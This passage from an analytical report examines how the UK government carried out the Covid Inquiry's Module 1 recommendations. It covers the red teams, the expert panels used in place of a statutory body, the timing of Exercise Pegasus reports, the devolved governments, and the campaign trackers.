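Hallett specified that red teams should come from outside government and the Civil Service. The government agreed that red teams were effective, but the ones it described were mostly internal. The Ministry of Defence has a team that encourages the use of red teams across government, and the Cabinet Office runs its own exercises on emerging threats. More than 680 civil servants had taken a course on challenging assumptions and avoiding groupthink in the six months before the government's response.

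The government also planned to test red teams in its next review of emergency capabilities. A pilot was due in autumn 2025 and the full review in early 2026. The Government Office for Science, which supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, would run a broader service from autumn 2026. The Cabinet Office and other departments could use it "on a case by case basis".

Members of an internal team know how departments work and can more easily read classified plans. But this arrangement seems to let officials decide whether their plans are challenged, and those most confident in a plan may see the least need to challenge it. Hallett wanted regular challenge, partly so that it would not depend on anyone doubting the plan.

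The government promised eight permanent groups of outside technical and scientific experts to advise on the National Security Risk Assessment, each with an independent chair and the freedom to set its own agenda. Five existed by July 2025. These groups could correct scientifically weak scenarios, and they can choose subjects without waiting for officials to ask, which is an improvement. However, their job is to review risks, and better risk assessments don't guarantee better plans.

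### The independent statutory body

Hallett proposed a new body to examine the plans themselves. It would have four duties:

- give the UK and devolved governments independent, strategic advice on preparedness;
- consult voluntary groups and directors of public health about protecting vulnerable people;
- assess how well prepared the whole UK was;
- recommend what capacity and capabilities it needed.

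Because legislation takes time, she asked for an interim, non-statutory version by July 2025. In January 2025, the government accepted that independent advice and assessment were "essential", but said that ministers must remain responsible for policy and spending. It would take more time to decide how to provide the advice. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* described this response as evasive.

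Hallett was not satisfied either. In her March letter she wrote that the old system had failed "in large part" because no single, permanent body could give independent advice and assess preparedness across the UK. She saw a tendency towards "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action" and asked for a clear plan with a timetable. Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, replied in a short letter on 4 April that a review of national resilience would deal with independent scrutiny and the Cabinet Office's role, and promised an update that summer (McFadden, 2025).

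The government published its Resilience Action Plan on 8 July 2025, ten days before Hallett's deadline for an interim body. In its update that day, the Cabinet Office said a new statutory body was not necessary. It agreed that more independent scrutiny was needed to reduce groupthink, but noted that the National Audit Office, a parliamentary committee and its own expert groups already provided some.

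Instead, the Cabinet Office would instruct the UK Resilience Academy, a government training body launched in April 2025, to convene panels of experts. Each panel would examine one whole-system risk and have a chair from outside government who knew the subject. It would read plans, interview officials and make recommendations. The government would publish any recommendations that were not classified, along with what it had done in response. The Scottish Government confirmed that it took part in a pilot in December 2025, and the panels were due to start work in April 2026.

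The panels could do much of what Hallett wanted. A panel that asked to read the national SARS plan would probably have quickly discovered that nobody could find it. A chair chosen for a specific risk may also know more about that risk than the head of a permanent body would.

The panels' main weakness is that they depend on the department they are meant to scrutinise. The Cabinet Office tells the Academy to convene them, so a minister who lost interest could let them lapse, whereas abolishing a statutory body normally takes legislation. The panels also examine risks in turn, so any one risk may go a long time between reviews. The government did not explain who would carry out the proposed duty to consult voluntary groups and directors of public health. The time needed for legislation does not explain why the government chose panels over a statutory body, because Hallett had asked for an interim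 body that needed no legislation.

Ministers may have another opportunity to reconsider in a coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the law that provides the national framework for responding to emergencies. The UK Government (2026) said in its latest progress report on the plan that it had asked for views on the review.

### Exercise Pegasus

The government carried out the recommendation for a pandemic exercise by holding a large one, Exercise Pegasus, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. Participants practised responding to the emergence of a pandemic, containing it and mitigating its effects. Before the exercise began, ministers called it the largest pandemic simulation in UK history, in a statement republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2025). Every UK government department was due to take part, along with the devolved governments and local emergency planners.

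Ministers told the UK Parliament afterwards that the disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The choice meant planners could not simply reuse the influenza plan or repeat what they had done for Covid-19.

Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025* reproduces a House of Lords exchange from early 2026 in which a minister said that each phase had involved 6,000 professionals and that 2,000 members of the public had taken part in the wider exercise, which included focus groups and surveys. One peer objected that a real pandemic is relentless, whereas Pegasus took place on separate days with weeks to recover between them. The minister replied that much of the value lay in ensuring that the right people and processes were in place and that people knew each other. Both points are reasonable, but Hallett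 had asked for a test of several waves over a number of years, and three separate days could show little about exhaustion. Another peer said that local planners now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained.

The government was slower to publish what it had learned. Hallett wanted a report within three months of the exercise and an action plan within six. If the exercise ended on 30 October 2025, those deadlines were 30 January and 30 April 2026. But the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, gave winter 2026 as the due date for the full report. That would also miss the government's own 12-month deadline.

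Ministers could reply that Pegasus was not finished, because they had planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026. If the deadlines ran from the end of August, the report would be due by the end of November and the action plan around February 2027, so a report published in winter would still be slightly late. The government argued that an exercise this large takes longer to evaluate, which is fair, but its own guidance recommends a report within three months.

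Officials used early findings in the March strategy, which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. They had hoped to publish the new strategy in autumn 2025.

The government has not committed to another pandemic exercise by 2028, as a three-year cycle would require. It plans one large national exercise a year until 2030 and wants to use some of them for other whole-system risks. There is a good case for that, given how much the old system concentrated on a single scenario. A smaller pandemic exercise every three years might satisfy both aims.

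### The devolved governments

In their responses to Hallett, all four governments opposed a single UK-wide strategy, partly because each is accountable to its own legislature, but they endorsed shared principles in the 2026 pandemic strategy. In 2025 the Scottish Government published a national protocol for learning lessons from emergencies, and in January 2026 it promised a "Cold Case" review of old debrief reports to check that organisations had dealt with them properly. The Welsh Government (2026) launched a public dashboard that April to show its progress. The UK government shares all the data from its risk assessment with the devolved governments and involves them in reviews of the method. This makes separate national assessments easier to produce, but Hallett wanted the governments to actually carry them out.

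### Who is keeping count

In July 2025 an MP asked the Cabinet Office for a timeline and target dates for the unfinished work. The minister, Oppong-Asare, replied in *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) by referring to the government's regular updates. That November the government launched its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025), whose summary charts counted recommendations as open or closed. This measure is crude because the government can close a recommendation it has only partly carried out, as it did with the one on structures. The Cabinet Office announced a redesign on 27 November 2026 in its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025).

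In August 2025, Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice told supporters in *From grief to justice* that the government had implemented eight of the ten Module 1 recommendations. This was generous, as the government itself had closed only two.

By September 2026 the campaign was more critical. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* describes its new tracker, which rated the government on 36 recommendations from the Inquiry's first three reports. The campaign judged 11 to be on track, 13 to have made moderate progress and 6 to have made little, and counted 6 as rejected. These figures cover far more than Module 1, so they do not show that the government had gone backwards since 2025. The campaign planned to publish separate assessments of the devolved governments in late 2026.

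Care Rights UK tracks the recommendations because governments often neglect inquiries once they are over. Its *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*, published in November 2026, notes that healthcare inquiries had made more than 1,400 recommendations over three decades, and that researchers had found evidence of action on only about 300. Some of the others may have led to changes that nobody recorded, which is also a reason to keep records. The campaign wants an independent national body to monitor the recommendations of every public inquiry.

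The government gave its main answers to Hallett under Keir Starmer. Andy Burnham has since succeeded him as Prime Minister, but there is no clear sign that this has changed the government's answers. In November 2026 the campaign counted six recommendations as rejected, the same number as in September.
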